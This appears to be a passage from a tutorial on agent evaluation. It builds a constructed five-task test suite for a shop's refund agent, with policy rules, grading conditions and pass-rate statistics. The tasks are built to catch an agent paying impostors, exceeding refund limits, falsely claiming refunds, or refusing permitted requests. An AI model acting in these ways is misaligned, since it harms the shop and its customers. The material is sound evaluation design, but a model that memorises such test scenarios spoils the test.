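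Anthropic also advises using a separate LLM judge for each quality, rather than one for all of them, and letting a judge return "Unknown" when it lacks evidence. The designer then has to decide how "Unknown" affects the score. Counting it as a pass would reward missing evidence, and counting it as a fail would add to the false fails, so for a hard condition it is best to send the run to a person.

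The task description or the policy should state everything that the graders check. If the shop wants the order number in every ticket, the policy has to include that rule. Neither should give away the answer, though. The agent should be told that it must verify customers, but not that this particular customer is an impostor.

### A small suite for the refund agent

The following suite is constructed. The lamp shop's agent has the five tools from the first example and a sixth, `create_ticket`, which passes a case to a colleague. Its policy has five rules:

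1. Before issuing a refund, verify that the customer owns the order.
2. If the verification fails, refuse, explain why and change nothing.
3. Refund at most $100 per order, and send a confirmation email for each refund.
4. For a larger request, don't issue any refund. Create a ticket with the order number and the amount.
5. Tell the customer truthfully what you have done.

| Task | Right end state | Other conditions | Main fault it catches |
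|---|---|---|---|
| A. The account holder asks for $60 back | One $60 refund and one email | Successful identity check before the refund | Skipping the check |
| B. A caller whose details don't match asks for the same refund | No change | An identity check; no attempted refund; a true reason for refusing | Ignoring the result of the check |
| C. The account holder asks for $150 back | One ticket with the order number and amount | No attempted refund; no claim that the refund was made | Exceeding the limit or splitting the refund |
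| D. The account holder asks for $95 back | One $95 refund and one email | Successful identity check before the refund | Refusing or handing over permitted requests |
| E. As in A, but `issue_refund` records the refund and then reports a timeout | One $60 refund and one email | Successful identity check before the refund; a true account of what happened | Paying twice or wrongly reporting failure |

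In each task, the grader compares the whole database and the outbox with the right end state, ignoring only timestamps and the wording of emails and tickets. Code checks the calls in the log, but no task requires an exact sequence of calls. An LLM judge decides only whether the agent gave a true reason in task B, claimed to have made a refund in task C, and described the result correctly in task E.

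Task B requires a call to `verify_identity` because the agent has no other way to find out that the details don't match. Task E doesn't require the agent to look up the order after the timeout, although that would be sensible. An agent that retries without checking will issue the refund twice, and both refunds will appear in the end state. For the task to be fair, the tool's description has to warn that a refund may have gone through despite a timeout, and `get_order` has to show any refunds.

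A run passes only if it meets every condition for its task, since each one protects the shop's money or the customer's trust. A separate judge scores courtesy and clarity, and the shop reports the average for passing runs. The shop also logs the number of turns and help searches for diagnosis, but these don't affect whether a run passes. If the judge that checks conditions in task B wrongly rejects 3% of good runs, a faultless agent's pass^4 on that task is only 89%, so a person should review runs that fail only because of the judge.

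The shop should report each task separately. A silent agent passes none of the five, and one that hands every case to a colleague passes only task C. An agent that calls `verify_identity`, ignores the result, pays whatever the customer asks for and retries after errors passes tasks A and D. Its 40% average would look mediocre, but its failure on task B would show that it pays impostors.

Before release, the shop could require that no run of task B ends in a refund. Twenty runs without a refund would be weak evidence, because an agent that pays impostors 10% of the time has a 12% chance of passing all 20. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 clean runs, preferably with varied names, orders and stories.

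Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, so the shop would need to add to its first five. New tasks could cover two requests for $75 on the same order, a customer who asks about someone else's order, and problems the shop's own customers complain about. Each new task would need its own four test runs, and the suite would need a new version number.
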